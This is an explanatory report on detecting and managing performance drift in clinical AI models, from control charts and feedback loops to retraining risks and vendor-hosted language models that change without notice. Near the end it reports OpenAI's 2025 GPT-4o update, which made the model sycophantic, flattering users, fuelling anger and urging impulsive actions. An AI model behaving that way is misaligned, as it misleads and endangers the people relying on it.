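| 100 | 67 or fewer caught in a month | 3.5 months | 54 years |
| 10 | 4 or fewer caught in a month | 21 months | 13 years |
| 10 | 5 or fewer caught in a month | 7 months | 2.5 years |
| 10 | CUSUM reaches 27 | 10 months | 14 years |

The CUSUM halves the time the small hospital takes to detect degradation, without adding false alarms. Saving up cases for a bigger sample does not help. If the hospital waited for 100 events before each check, it could check only once every ten months and would take 35 months on average to detect the degradation.

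Checking a model's predictions against labels detects any decay that affects the chosen measure, whatever the cause. But an average can hide a decline in one group of patients, and measuring sensitivity requires the hospital to find the cases the model missed. IHI warns that checking a model against outcomes such as death or readmission takes significant time, data integration and analytical skill.

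### What this means for a small institution

These waits do not include label delay, the time an outcome takes to appear. If that takes 30 days, the small hospital waits 22 months instead of 21. With a two-year delay, like the leukaemia model's, it waits 45 months, which is longer than some models stay in use.

A small hospital can still detect a collapse in sensitivity. If sensitivity falls to 30%, the monthly chart has an 85% chance of raising an alarm in the first month. But the hospital cannot detect a moderate decline in reasonable time, even though a fall from 80% to 70% increases missed cases by half.

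A small hospital waits longer for the alarm than a large one but misses fewer extra cases in the meantime. With 10 events a month, the fall in sensitivity causes one extra missed case a month, or about 21 before the alarm, on average. The large hospital has 10 extra missed cases a month, or about 35 before the alarm. Ten small hospitals using the same model, each relying on its own chart, would miss about 210 extra cases in total. If they pooled their results, they would have 100 events a month and would miss about 35.

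Pooling works only for a decline that the hospitals share. If one of the ten changes a laboratory code and the model's sensitivity there falls to 70%, the pooled figure falls only to 79%, and the chart will almost never signal the drop. A small institution therefore needs data from others to detect slow, shared decline, but has to find local faults itself, mostly through telemetry.

### How a useful model spoils its own scorecard

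Label feedback, which Kopanitsa raised but did not model, can distort even complete labels. Suppose a model flags 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of returning to hospital within a month. If staff do nothing, 40 return, and the model's positive predictive value, the share of flags that come true, is 40%. If staff respond to the flags by arranging early follow-up appointments that halve the risk, only 20 return. The positive predictive value drops to 20% because the appointments prevented returns, even though the model has not degraded.

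The model can also appear to improve because staff stop trusting it. If they follow up only half of the flagged patients, 30 return, which makes the model look more accurate. This could hide a real decline in accuracy.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) works through this case of a readmission model and compares ways to correct for it.

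One remedy is to randomise the follow-up appointments. If each flagged patient has an 80% chance of an appointment, the 20% who go without show what would have happened if no flagged patient had been given one. The analyst counts each of these patients five times so that they represent the whole flagged group. This gives an unbiased estimate, but one flagged patient in five misses an appointment that might have helped. A hospital might accept that if the follow-up is a phone call, but it could not withhold sepsis treatment in this way.

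A hospital can instead leave the decisions to clinicians, estimate from the records how likely each patient was to get an appointment, and apply the same weighting. No patient loses care, but the hospital has to run a separate study of clinicians' habits before monitoring can start. It also has to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes, which no data can confirm. The method fails if clinicians always follow the model, because there are no untreated high-risk patients to learn from. Feng and colleagues point out that a more accurate model makes this more likely.

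For this case, Feng and colleagues favour testing instead whether the predicted risks are more extreme than the observed outcomes in any group of patients, given the treatment they actually received. This test needs no weights or preliminary study, though without randomisation it still relies on complete records. The model must supply a separate risk for each treatment option, which ordinary risk scores do not do. The result is also harder to explain than a predictive value, and an alarm may come from one small group for whom the model was badly calibrated from the start.

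Feng and colleagues tested these methods in twelve simulated scenarios. The uncorrected chart was the fastest to detect a decline that affected every patient, partly because the feedback had already pushed the predictive value down, but it was among the slowest in some other scenarios. Of the corrected methods, the test for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect a real decline. Randomisation sped up detection only when the change affected patients on the less common treatment. These results come from one simulated hospital, but they show that a control chart of raw outcomes is unreliable once a model influences care.

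### The case for tests that need few labels

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal hypothesis tests, which have known error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Their procedure starts with the inputs, which need no labels. If a test finds a significant change, the institution collects labels and tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable margin, τ, which it sets in advance on clinical grounds:

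H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  against  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

An institution can test whether a model's performance has fallen by more than a set margin since before deployment. The margin matters because a large hospital will sooner or later find a statistically significant decline that makes no difference to anyone. The institution can also test current performance against a fixed minimum. If performance has fallen, it looks for the patients most affected and concentrates further labelling and repair on them.

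The difficulty is getting enough labels. By a rough calculation, a hospital needs about 109 outcome events to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% in a single test at the 5% level. If 5% of patients have the outcome, staff would have to review nearly 2,200 randomly chosen records to find that many.

Dolin and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this. Staff can label the most informative records, such as those where the model is least certain. They can also use an early or approximate outcome in place of the real one, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, or a billing code instead of a diagnosis. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that these substitute labels add noise and can themselves become less reliable over time. Epic's sepsis model illustrates the risk of using billing codes to stand in for a disease.

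The paper also objects to rival approaches. It argues that models that update themselves continuously need frequent labels and leave no fixed version to audit, and that Bayesian change-point detection, which calculates the probability that a change has just occurred, depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. These objections are fair, but this is a position paper without experiments, and it lists the shortage of labels as an open problem at nearly every stage. It makes a good case for deciding error rates and margins in advance, but it does not show that a hospital with few labels can detect a decline much sooner. It also leaves out systems that generate text, which raise further problems.

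### Using other models as a second opinion

Researchers at Stanford have tried to monitor a model in use without labels by training other models to check its answers. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) monitored a commercial, FDA-cleared program that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. They trained five models of different designs for the same task on 18,370 publicly available scans. All five process every new scan, and the number that agree with the commercial program indicates how far a radiologist should trust its answer. The method requires no access to the program's internals.

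On 2,919 scans from Stanford, the results were as follows.

| | Commercial program right | Commercial program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The program was wrong 9% of the time when all five models agreed with it and 35% of the time when at least one disagreed, so disagreement is a useful warning. But all five models also agreed with the program on 138 of its 592 errors, nearly a quarter. These were mostly very faint bleeds or features that closely resemble bleeding, which all the models misread in the same way. Fang and colleagues worry that full agreement in such cases could give radiologists false confidence.

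The value of the warnings depends on how common bleeding is. Fang and colleagues set stricter thresholds for a warning than a single disagreement, and assumed that a radiologist would always be right on a second look. For scans that the program had marked as showing a bleed, the warnings improved accuracy by 4.7% when 30% of patients had a bleed and by 38% when 5% did, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of scans. For scans marked clear, they improved accuracy by 3.4% at 30% prevalence, with 1.1% false alarms, but by only 0.41% at 5% prevalence, with 1.4% false alarms. Stanford's outpatient and emergency departments, where 9% and 7% of scans show bleeds, are closer to the 5% case.

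This method checks individual scans and has not yet been shown to detect when a model has degraded. Fang and colleagues propose tracking the rate of agreement over time, since a fall would suggest a new scanner or a different mix of patients, but they did not test this. The five models could also drift and need maintenance of their own. Training them takes thousands of labelled scans for each task, which rules out most small hospitals. In a Stanford policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that the method also worked less well for some gender, age and racial groups. They conclude that monitoring "cannot rest solely with individual institutions" and that policymakers should consider requiring vendors to make it possible.

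### False alarms

A deployer that runs many tests will get alarms even if nothing has changed, because at the 5% level one test in twenty raises a false alarm. Mayo's platform colours an input red if it has drifted significantly at that level, so with 126 inputs about six would be red by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one red input would be 99.8%. Testing even a single input every day on fresh data would give about 18 false alarms a year.

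The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. For 126 inputs, 5% becomes 0.04%. This makes the tests less sensitive to real changes. With 1,000 patients in each group, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need a gap of 0.09 to raise an alarm, up from 0.06. Dolin and colleagues recommend newer procedures that limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which reduces sensitivity less.

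Statistical correction reduces only the false alarms that arise by chance. Many other alarms are correct but not worth acting on, because the input that changed hardly affects the model. Mayo's ranking of inputs by importance helps with these, as does waiting to see whether a change persists, though waiting gives a real fault more time to do damage. A sensible compromise is to act at once on a missing input but wait a week or two to see whether a gradual shift persists.

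Too many alarms also use up the capacity that monitoring depends on. If an analyst needs half a day to investigate each one, six false alarms take three working days. A team in that position will probably start to ignore alarms.

### When an input alarm means a real loss

In theory, if only the mix of patients changes and the link between inputs and outcome stays the same, a model remains as accurate as before for any given kind of patient. Its overall performance falls if the growing groups are ones it handled badly. A change in how the hospital records its data is more dangerous, because a blank or rescaled value no longer means what it meant in training.

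The best direct evidence comes from seven hospitals in Toronto. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients to simulate deploying a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Their detector uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare the model's outputs for earlier and more recent patients, so it responds mainly to changes that affect those outputs.

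The shifts it detected were associated with worse performance, though unevenly. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of clotting). After each change, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After the BNP change, it also fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases. Declines of that size in one group can be missed in a hospital-wide average. Whether an alarm counts as true can also depend on the measure. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community to academic hospitals, AUROC for younger patients rose by 0.07, while another measure, which gives more weight to finding rare cases, fell by 0.26.

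The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, the same kind of change that forced the CHARTwatch team to rescale its values. It also found none when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. But a rolling 14-day window detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave, so a long comparison period can average out a short crisis.

Subasri and colleagues mostly examined changes they already had reason to suspect, so their results provide little evidence of how many alarms in an ordinary month would be worth pursuing. The study of medical images found that data can drift without a change in performance, so steady accuracy does not prove that the inputs are unchanged.

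An input alarm deserves most attention when the input is important to the model, the risk scores have also moved, and nobody can identify a harmless cause such as a seasonal outbreak. Staff can start by checking the data feed, which takes hours and would have found Mayo's troponin fault. If the feed is sound, they can review a sample of recent cases from the patients whose data changed, since a decline is most likely to show there and the hospital can label only a few cases.

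## When should a model be updated, and how can an update go wrong?

An institution should update a model when it knows what has gone wrong and a repair would make a practical difference. It should start with the smallest repair that addresses the cause, since updates can also do harm.

### Five repairs

The repairs below run from the least effort to the most.

| Repair | Evidence that points to it | What stays the same |
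|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | An input is missing, late or in different units | The model and its threshold |
| Move the decision threshold | The ranking of patients holds, but there are too many alerts or missed cases | The scores |
| Recalibrate | The ranking holds, but stated risks no longer match outcomes | The ranking |
| Retrain | The ranking has got worse although the data are sound, and there are enough reliable new labels | The outcome predicted and the list of inputs |
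| Replace | The design or the labels were wrong from the start, or retraining has failed | Nothing |

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the advice of a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. The group recommends first confirming that performance has fallen, then looking for changes in the patients or the measurements, and finally checking whether anyone has changed the labels or the definition of the disease. A hospital still waiting for labels has to begin with the measurements. Urgency depends on the speed and size of the change. A sudden, large drift in a triage system may justify suspending it at once, while a slow, small drift in a screening tool can wait for planned maintenance.

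Sometimes the hospital cannot undo the change that caused the problem. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening AI that began recalling three times as many women for further tests after a software update to the mammography equipment slightly changed the images. The AI itself had not changed. The remedy was a new decision threshold for that version of the scanner software.

### Recalibrating System A

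Recalibration passes each old risk through a formula:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

The logit is the log-odds from the calibration equation, and a and b are the intercept and slope that the hospital measures on recent patients. For System A, Kopanitsa's intensive-care model, the later intercept was −0.36 and the later slope was 0.71. A predicted risk of 80% has a logit of 1.39. Multiplying by 0.71 and subtracting 0.36 gives 0.62, which is a risk of about 65%. The formula raises risks below about 22% and lowers those above it.

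This formula works only if the intercept and slope come from the same fit. Analysts often estimate the intercept separately, with the slope fixed at 1, and that intercept can't be used in the formula.

Recalibration cannot restore the AUROC that System A lost, because the formula leaves patients in the same order. For the same reason, a ward that uses only one threshold can move that threshold instead of recalibrating. If the ward wants an alert at a true risk of 50%, it can recalibrate the scores and keep the threshold at 50%, or keep the old scores and move the threshold to 62%, and it will get alerts for the same patients either way. Recalibration is worth the extra work when clinicians read the risk itself or when different teams use different thresholds.

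The hospital should fix the data feed before recalibrating the model, even when the calibration figures look easy to correct. System A's slope fell as more of its inputs went missing, so a and b average over patients with and without complete data. Recalibrating would lower high scores that were based on complete data and may have been right. If the IT department later fixed the feed, the correction would be wrong for nearly every patient.

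### What retraining gains

Retraining is the usual response to drift, but often not the best one. Davis and colleagues warn that retraining on recent patients alone discards what the old model learned, risks overfitting (fitting the quirks of a small sample) and may do no better than recalibration. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* gives the same reason why a complete refit is usually not the first choice in clinical use. It also lists options in between, such as adjusting an existing model's weights or adding a new input.

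Retraining can still help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts at triage whether an emergency patient will need a bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the next six years. Its average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months, and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Accuracy rose from 83% to about 86% on either schedule. Retraining every three months therefore brought no further improvement, though it doubled the number of updates that someone has to check. The unchanged model deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022, so much of the benefit of retraining probably came from a few unusual years.

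The choice of training data can matter more than the schedule. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) used glucose readings from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They split the records into six periods and compared four update policies. Retraining on all past data gave an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.65, depending on the analysis. Retraining on the latest period alone gave 0.60 to 0.61, about the same as never updating. Retraining on a random sample from all past periods, no larger on average than one period, did about as well as using all past data. The latest-period policy therefore did worse because its data covered a narrower range of patients, and not just because it used less data.

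Bilionis and colleagues also report that this policy consistently widened gaps between groups of patients, but their averages only partly support this. Of the three retraining policies, it had the largest gaps in the share of true cases found by age, family income and caregiver's education, but the smallest gap between boys and girls. All these models were weak, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the scores.

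### Learning from outcomes the model has changed

The most serious objection to routine retraining is that using a model changes the records on which its successor is trained. The readmission model described earlier flags patients who have a 40% risk of returning to hospital, or 20% if staff arrange a follow-up appointment. After a year of appointments, a model retrained on the records, with no input for the appointment, predicts a 20% risk for such patients. If the hospital flags only patients above 30%, it stops flagging them, staff stop arranging their appointments, and 40% return. The new model would have passed a test on held-out records from the same year, because the appointments lowered readmissions in those records too.

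*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes how, when an existing score already drives treatment, a new score fitted to the resulting data is miscalibrated once it replaces the old one. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that worse discrimination after launch may be a sign that a model is helping patients. A hospital that responded by retraining the model could therefore remove the benefit.

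*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposite distortion, in which the harm comes from false alarms that appear to come true. For example, a model might wrongly predict that an intensive-care patient will die. If the doctor believes the prediction and gives palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies, the false alarm enters the records as a correct prediction.

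Adam and colleagues simulated this with 31,269 stays at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital whose codes changed in 2008. With accurate labels, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on the first two years and never updated. But when doctors followed every prediction and the false alarms altered the labels, the model that was never updated did better. AUROC did not reliably show the damage. In one test it stayed stable over 50 updates, while the share of survivors the model had wrongly predicted would die rose steadily from 20%.

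Refitting the model on only the past year's data was among the worst policies in this simulation, though Nestor and colleagues had found that the same policy adapted fastest to the 2008 change of codes. A policy that works well when the data change can therefore work badly when the model has influenced the outcomes, and a hospital may face both problems in the same year.

Adam and colleagues call theirs a worst-case analysis, and false alarms multiplied more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. A later simulation by Vaid and colleagues (2023) still found large losses. It used data from 130,000 critical care admissions, and a single retraining cut the specificity of a model that predicts death by 9% to 39%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Specificity here is the share of survivors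 the model correctly leaves unflagged.

The simulation also showed that one model can spoil the data for another. When the researchers deployed a kidney-injury model and then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When they deployed both models together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital therefore needs a list of every model in use on a ward before it retrains any of them. Vaid and colleagues advise developers to simulate the updating plan at each site and to record when predictions influence decisions, since most remedies depend on that record.

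Evidence from a model in real use suggests that retraining does less harm than in the 2020 worst case. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, the early warning system in Toronto. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts to estimate how often an alert prevented a patient's deterioration, then simulated retraining with a range of values for that rate. The simulation closest to CHARTwatch assumed a rate of 10%. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts, whereas the 2020 worst case assumed blind trust. The estimated loss was under 2% of AUROC per round of retraining, but the losses added up over successive rounds.

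One remedy is to leave the affected patients out of the training data. Adam and colleagues found that dropping every patient the model had flagged worked nearly as well as dropping only those with false labels, whom a real hospital cannot identify. Colacci and colleagues dropped patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and concluded that this may help. However, the flagged patients who remain all deteriorated, so a model trained on them could overestimate the risk for similar patients. Recalibration needs the same caution as retraining because a and b are estimated from the same altered outcomes.

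### A better model that misses more of some patients

An update can improve a model's average performance while making it much less useful for one group. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated adding laboratory results to a model used three hours after a patient reaches the emergency department to predict hospital admission. About one visit in six had no results by then. The researchers compared the extended model with one retrained on the old inputs alone, and had each flag the top 20% of about 23,600 test visits.

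| | Retrained on old inputs | With laboratory results added |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.767 | 0.802 |
| Share of all admitted patients flagged | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Share of admitted patients without results flagged | 18.8% | 4.2% |

The last row means that the extended model flagged about 38 of 889 admitted patients without laboratory results, compared with 167 after ordinary retraining. At a second hospital, the share fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

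Most of the loss occurred because doctors order tests for patients who look ill, so the model learned that an untested patient is probably at lower risk. That is true on average, and the new scores for untested patients were better calibrated than the old ones, but these patients now ranked below tested patients on the same list. One could defend the trade-off because, for each admitted patient without test results that the extended model stopped flagging, it flagged about three more who had results. But an early alert may matter most for a patient nobody has tested yet.

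Siddappa and colleagues largely solved the problem by changing the alert list instead of the model. They reserved the same share of alerts for untested patients as before, which in effect gave tested and untested patients separate thresholds. This brought the share flagged among admitted patients without results back to 18.7%, while the share among all admitted patients fell only from 38.4% to 38.1%. But at the first hospital, the share flagged among admitted Black patients without results was still slightly lower than after ordinary retraining, at 11.7% compared with 14.2%. Overall AUROC would not have shown any of this, so a hospital has to check alerts separately for patients who lack the new input.

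### Four ways to keep a model working

Hospitals have mostly relied on complaints to learn that a model needs attention. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) proposes a scheme that adds three earlier safeguards and uses complaints as a last resort.

Preventive work takes place during design, when developers choose inputs whose link with the outcome is likely to last, or build a model that learns continuously, though such a model needs monitoring in case it learns something wrong. Preemptive work means identifying planned changes, such as a software upgrade or a new clinical guideline, and adapting the affected models beforehand. This could have caught Mayo's new troponin code before it went live. Responsive work uses monitoring data to trigger an update, and can handle gradual changes that nobody announced. Reactive work starts when a clinician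 reports a problem. It can reveal faults that accuracy measures miss, such as a score that arrives too late to use, but by then patients may have been at risk and users may have lost trust.

Data scientists would lead the preventive and responsive work, and clinicians and IT staff would lead the other two. The scheme's weakness is that tracking planned changes across many models takes continuous expert attention. Preemptive work is probably still the best choice for a small hospital, because responsive updating depends on labels, which a small hospital collects slowly. One person who hears about every laboratory and software change can prevent a fault without any labels.

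### Changes approved in advance

For a medical device, a change to the model can also require a regulator's permission. A manufacturer can obtain the FDA's permission in advance by including a predetermined change control plan in its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes set out in it without a new application. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the changes, provide a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Rotalinti and colleagues add that a plan includes a procedure for reversing updates that make performance worse.

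A plan might allow a company to retrain a scan-reading program on images from newer scanners, provided that each version reaches a stated sensitivity. A new medical purpose would generally need a new application. Updates under such plans don't yet seem to be common. Bilionis and colleagues note that few approved AI devices are reported to have been retrained after deployment, though this is only indirect evidence, since a manufacturer can have a plan and not use it.

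The plan makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring and managing drift. Rotalinti and colleagues say that regulators typically enforce this through audits and reporting requirements instead of monitoring devices themselves. But a version that passes the manufacturer's tests can still fail on a hospital's data feed or produce too many alerts at the threshold the hospital has chosen, so the hospital still has to know which version is running, test it on local patients and tell staff what has changed.

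### Making the change

A safe update starts with a version record that identifies the model, its training data, the mapping of each input, the threshold and the date of every change. For each prediction, the hospital should also store which version produced it, whether a clinician saw it and what the clinician did. Without those details, nobody can tell which outcomes the model may have influenced, and the next retraining will use data of unknown quality.

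The new version should then run on live local data while clinicians continue to see only the old version's scores. The team can compare both versions' scores for the same patients, focusing on patients whom only one version flags. In the diabetes study, up to 7% of predictions flipped between successive versions. At 7%, 1,000 patients would produce 70 charts to review, which even a small hospital could manage. The team should also compare results for each main patient group and for patients with missing inputs. It cannot judge the new version's accuracy until these patients' outcomes are known.

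Someone with the authority to refuse an update should decide whether to approve it, using limits set before the results arrive. These might be a minimum sensitivity, a maximum number of alerts per shift and a maximum loss of performance in any group. A small hospital won't have enough cases to prove that the new version is better, but it can reject one that doubles the alerts or stops flagging patients its clinicians would want to see.

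A silent run cannot show how clinicians will respond, so the release should begin on one ward. Staff there need to know about the update, because they may have learned when to distrust the old version. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' difficulty in understanding how an update has changed a system, and finds that the possible remedies have risks or significant limitations. A notice is at least a first step, and Davis and colleagues cite an American surgical risk calculator that displays a banner about recent updates and a request to report concerns.

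To roll back an update, the team needs the old model, threshold and input mappings. Before releasing the update, it should check that the old version still runs on the current data feed. If a laboratory has retired a code since the old mapping was written, restoring that mapping would bring back a missing input. Even a successful rollback restores the fault that prompted the update, so the team must decide beforehand whether the old version is safe enough to use or the ward should work without the system until a better one is ready.

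## What changes when the model is a vendor's and can change without notice?

The safeguards for updates described so far depend on the institution being able to decide when its model changes and return to the old version. It can do neither with most large language models, the systems that draft letters, summarise records and answer questions, because the vendor runs the model on its own computers. The institution's software sends text to the model over the internet through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and gets text back.

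Suppose a clinic uses such a model to draft replies to patients' messages. The clinic's software adds instructions to each message, such as a rule never to change a dose. If the clinic has bought a finished product, the vendor also adds its own instructions, called the system prompt. Safety filters may block the message or the reply, and serving software runs the model across many chips. The vendor can change its instructions, the filters or the serving software, and the clinic sees only the drafts. Basic telemetry, such as response times, is little help because the model produces fluent wrong answers as quickly as right ones.

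### Three published failures

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

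The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

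The faults that affected Anthropic's Claude models in summer 2025 lasted much longer, and none of them involved a new model. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. According to a summary of the company's post-mortem, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports a peak of 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. For customers who reached the same model through Amazon's cloud, the peak was only 0.18%.

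Two more faults began in late August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's choices. By then developers were sharing examples of poor answers online. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic identified the faults only after many such complaints. Its own tests had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the misrouting from 5 August to 4 September.

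In spring 2026 Claude Code got worse again, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three new reasons. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, to shorten delays. It told users about the change and reversed it on 7 April after complaints. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made the tool discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, then withdrew it four days later when a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. Fortune (2026) quotes a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

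| Episode | What changed | How long it lasted | Would a fixed model version have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | The model | About 5 days, including the rollback | Probably |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Serving software | 30 days for the longest fault in the incident log | No |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | A default setting, session handling, the system prompt | 34, 15 and 4 days | No, but direct use of the API would have |

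Users noticed the problems first in both Claude episodes. Anthropic began looking into the 2026 reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and finding its cause took more than a week. OpenAI detected its problem faster, through both its own monitoring and user feedback. One likely reason is that its update changed the model's manner for everyone at once, whereas the Claude faults affected a minority of requests, and which ones changed over time.

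A clinic that waits for the vendor to announce a fault may use a degraded system for weeks. It is unclear how often this happens, because the known cases are those that were large enough for users to complain about and that vendors chose to explain.

### What pinning does

Vendors usually offer dated versions of a model, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. Requesting one by its exact name is called pinning. Software can instead request an alias, which always points to the current version. Google moved its alias gemini-flash-latest to a new model in January 2026 and to another in May, so software that used the alias switched models both times, even if the institution running it had changed nothing.

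Pinning a model version would probably have avoided the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI made that update in ChatGPT, and the GPT-4o versions it still lists for its API date from August and November 2024. But pinning holds only the model constant. The customers whose Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers had requested the right version. In the 2026 episode, customers who called the API with their own instructions were unaffected because all three changes were in Anthropic's products.

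A pinned name can also lead to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it deprecated the model and began routing all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. At Anthropic, a request for a retired Claude model fails with an error. A redirect is more dangerous than an error if no one reads the vendor's notices, because the clinic's drafting tool keeps running on a model that nobody at the clinic has tested, whereas an error stops the tool and forces someone to act. If the vendor's response identifies the model that answered, the clinic's software can guard against this by stopping when the name differs from the approved one.

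An institution can avoid most of these changes by downloading a model's weights (the numbers that define it) and running that copy. It then has to supply the hardware and staff, and maintain the serving software itself.

### How much notice vendors give

Vendors eventually retire every pinned version of their models. In late 2026, their published notice periods ranged from six months to no fixed period.

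| Vendor | Published minimum | Recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised versions; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 6 months. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google | No fixed period for stable models | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days. Gemini 4 Argon: 14 days |

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's notice periods have an exception for safety and compliance, in which case it gives as much notice as is reasonably possible. OpenAI did not publicly invoke the exception when it announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. In one thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains of a shutdown "without required notice".

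Anthropic has shortened the notice it promises before retiring a model. An old version of its policy, *Model Deprecations*, whose last entry is from September 2024, promised at least six months for most models. The current version, *Model deprecations*, promises 60 days, though it also gives each active model an earliest retirement date, usually a year after release. Those dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic runs. Amazon Bedrock and Google's service set their own, so an institution that buys through a cloud company has to check which schedule applies. Microsoft sets retirement at 18 months after launch for generally available models on its cloud, with shorter notice in an emergency.

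In its spring 2026 Google Cloud rules, Google said only that it would announce a stable model's retirement date after releasing the model's successor. In September 2026, Google told developers that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's log, dates the notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2 November and the rerouting of requests to 1 December. For previews, a reply in the forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* promises at least two weeks' notice, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 11 days. An institution should not build a service on a preview unless it can switch models within days or do without the service.

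### What a forced migration takes

Anthropic retired the 5 August 2025 version of Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026. An institution that adopted it immediately could use it for a year, and one that first spent six months on procurement and validation could use it for six months. Both had about 60 days to move to another model.

That is enough time only if the institution already has a fixed local test set. For the clinic, this might be 300 past messages with the names removed, each with an answer or checklist agreed by its clinicians. The set should include routine questions, rare but dangerous ones, and cases that an earlier model got wrong. If a new model makes no serious errors in n cases, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 cases and 5% for 60. At a 1% error rate, a clinic handling 1,000 messages a week could still get ten seriously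 wrong drafts each week.

The clinic should keep the test set on its own computers, because a vendor's testing platform can close too. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its platform for storing and running such tests, to close on 30 November 2026, in the middle of a round of model retirements. The clinic should also save the old model's answers, because nobody can rerun that model for comparison once the vendor withdraws it. The clinic also can't return to the old model if the new one performs poorly.

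The clinic then has to repeat validation on the new model. Clinicians score both models' answers to the test set, ideally without knowing which model wrote which. At three minutes an answer, 300 answers from each model take one reviewer 30 hours. Next, the clinic does a silent run on live messages, as with any other update. The silent run is possible only while both models are available, so the clinic can't leave it to the last week.

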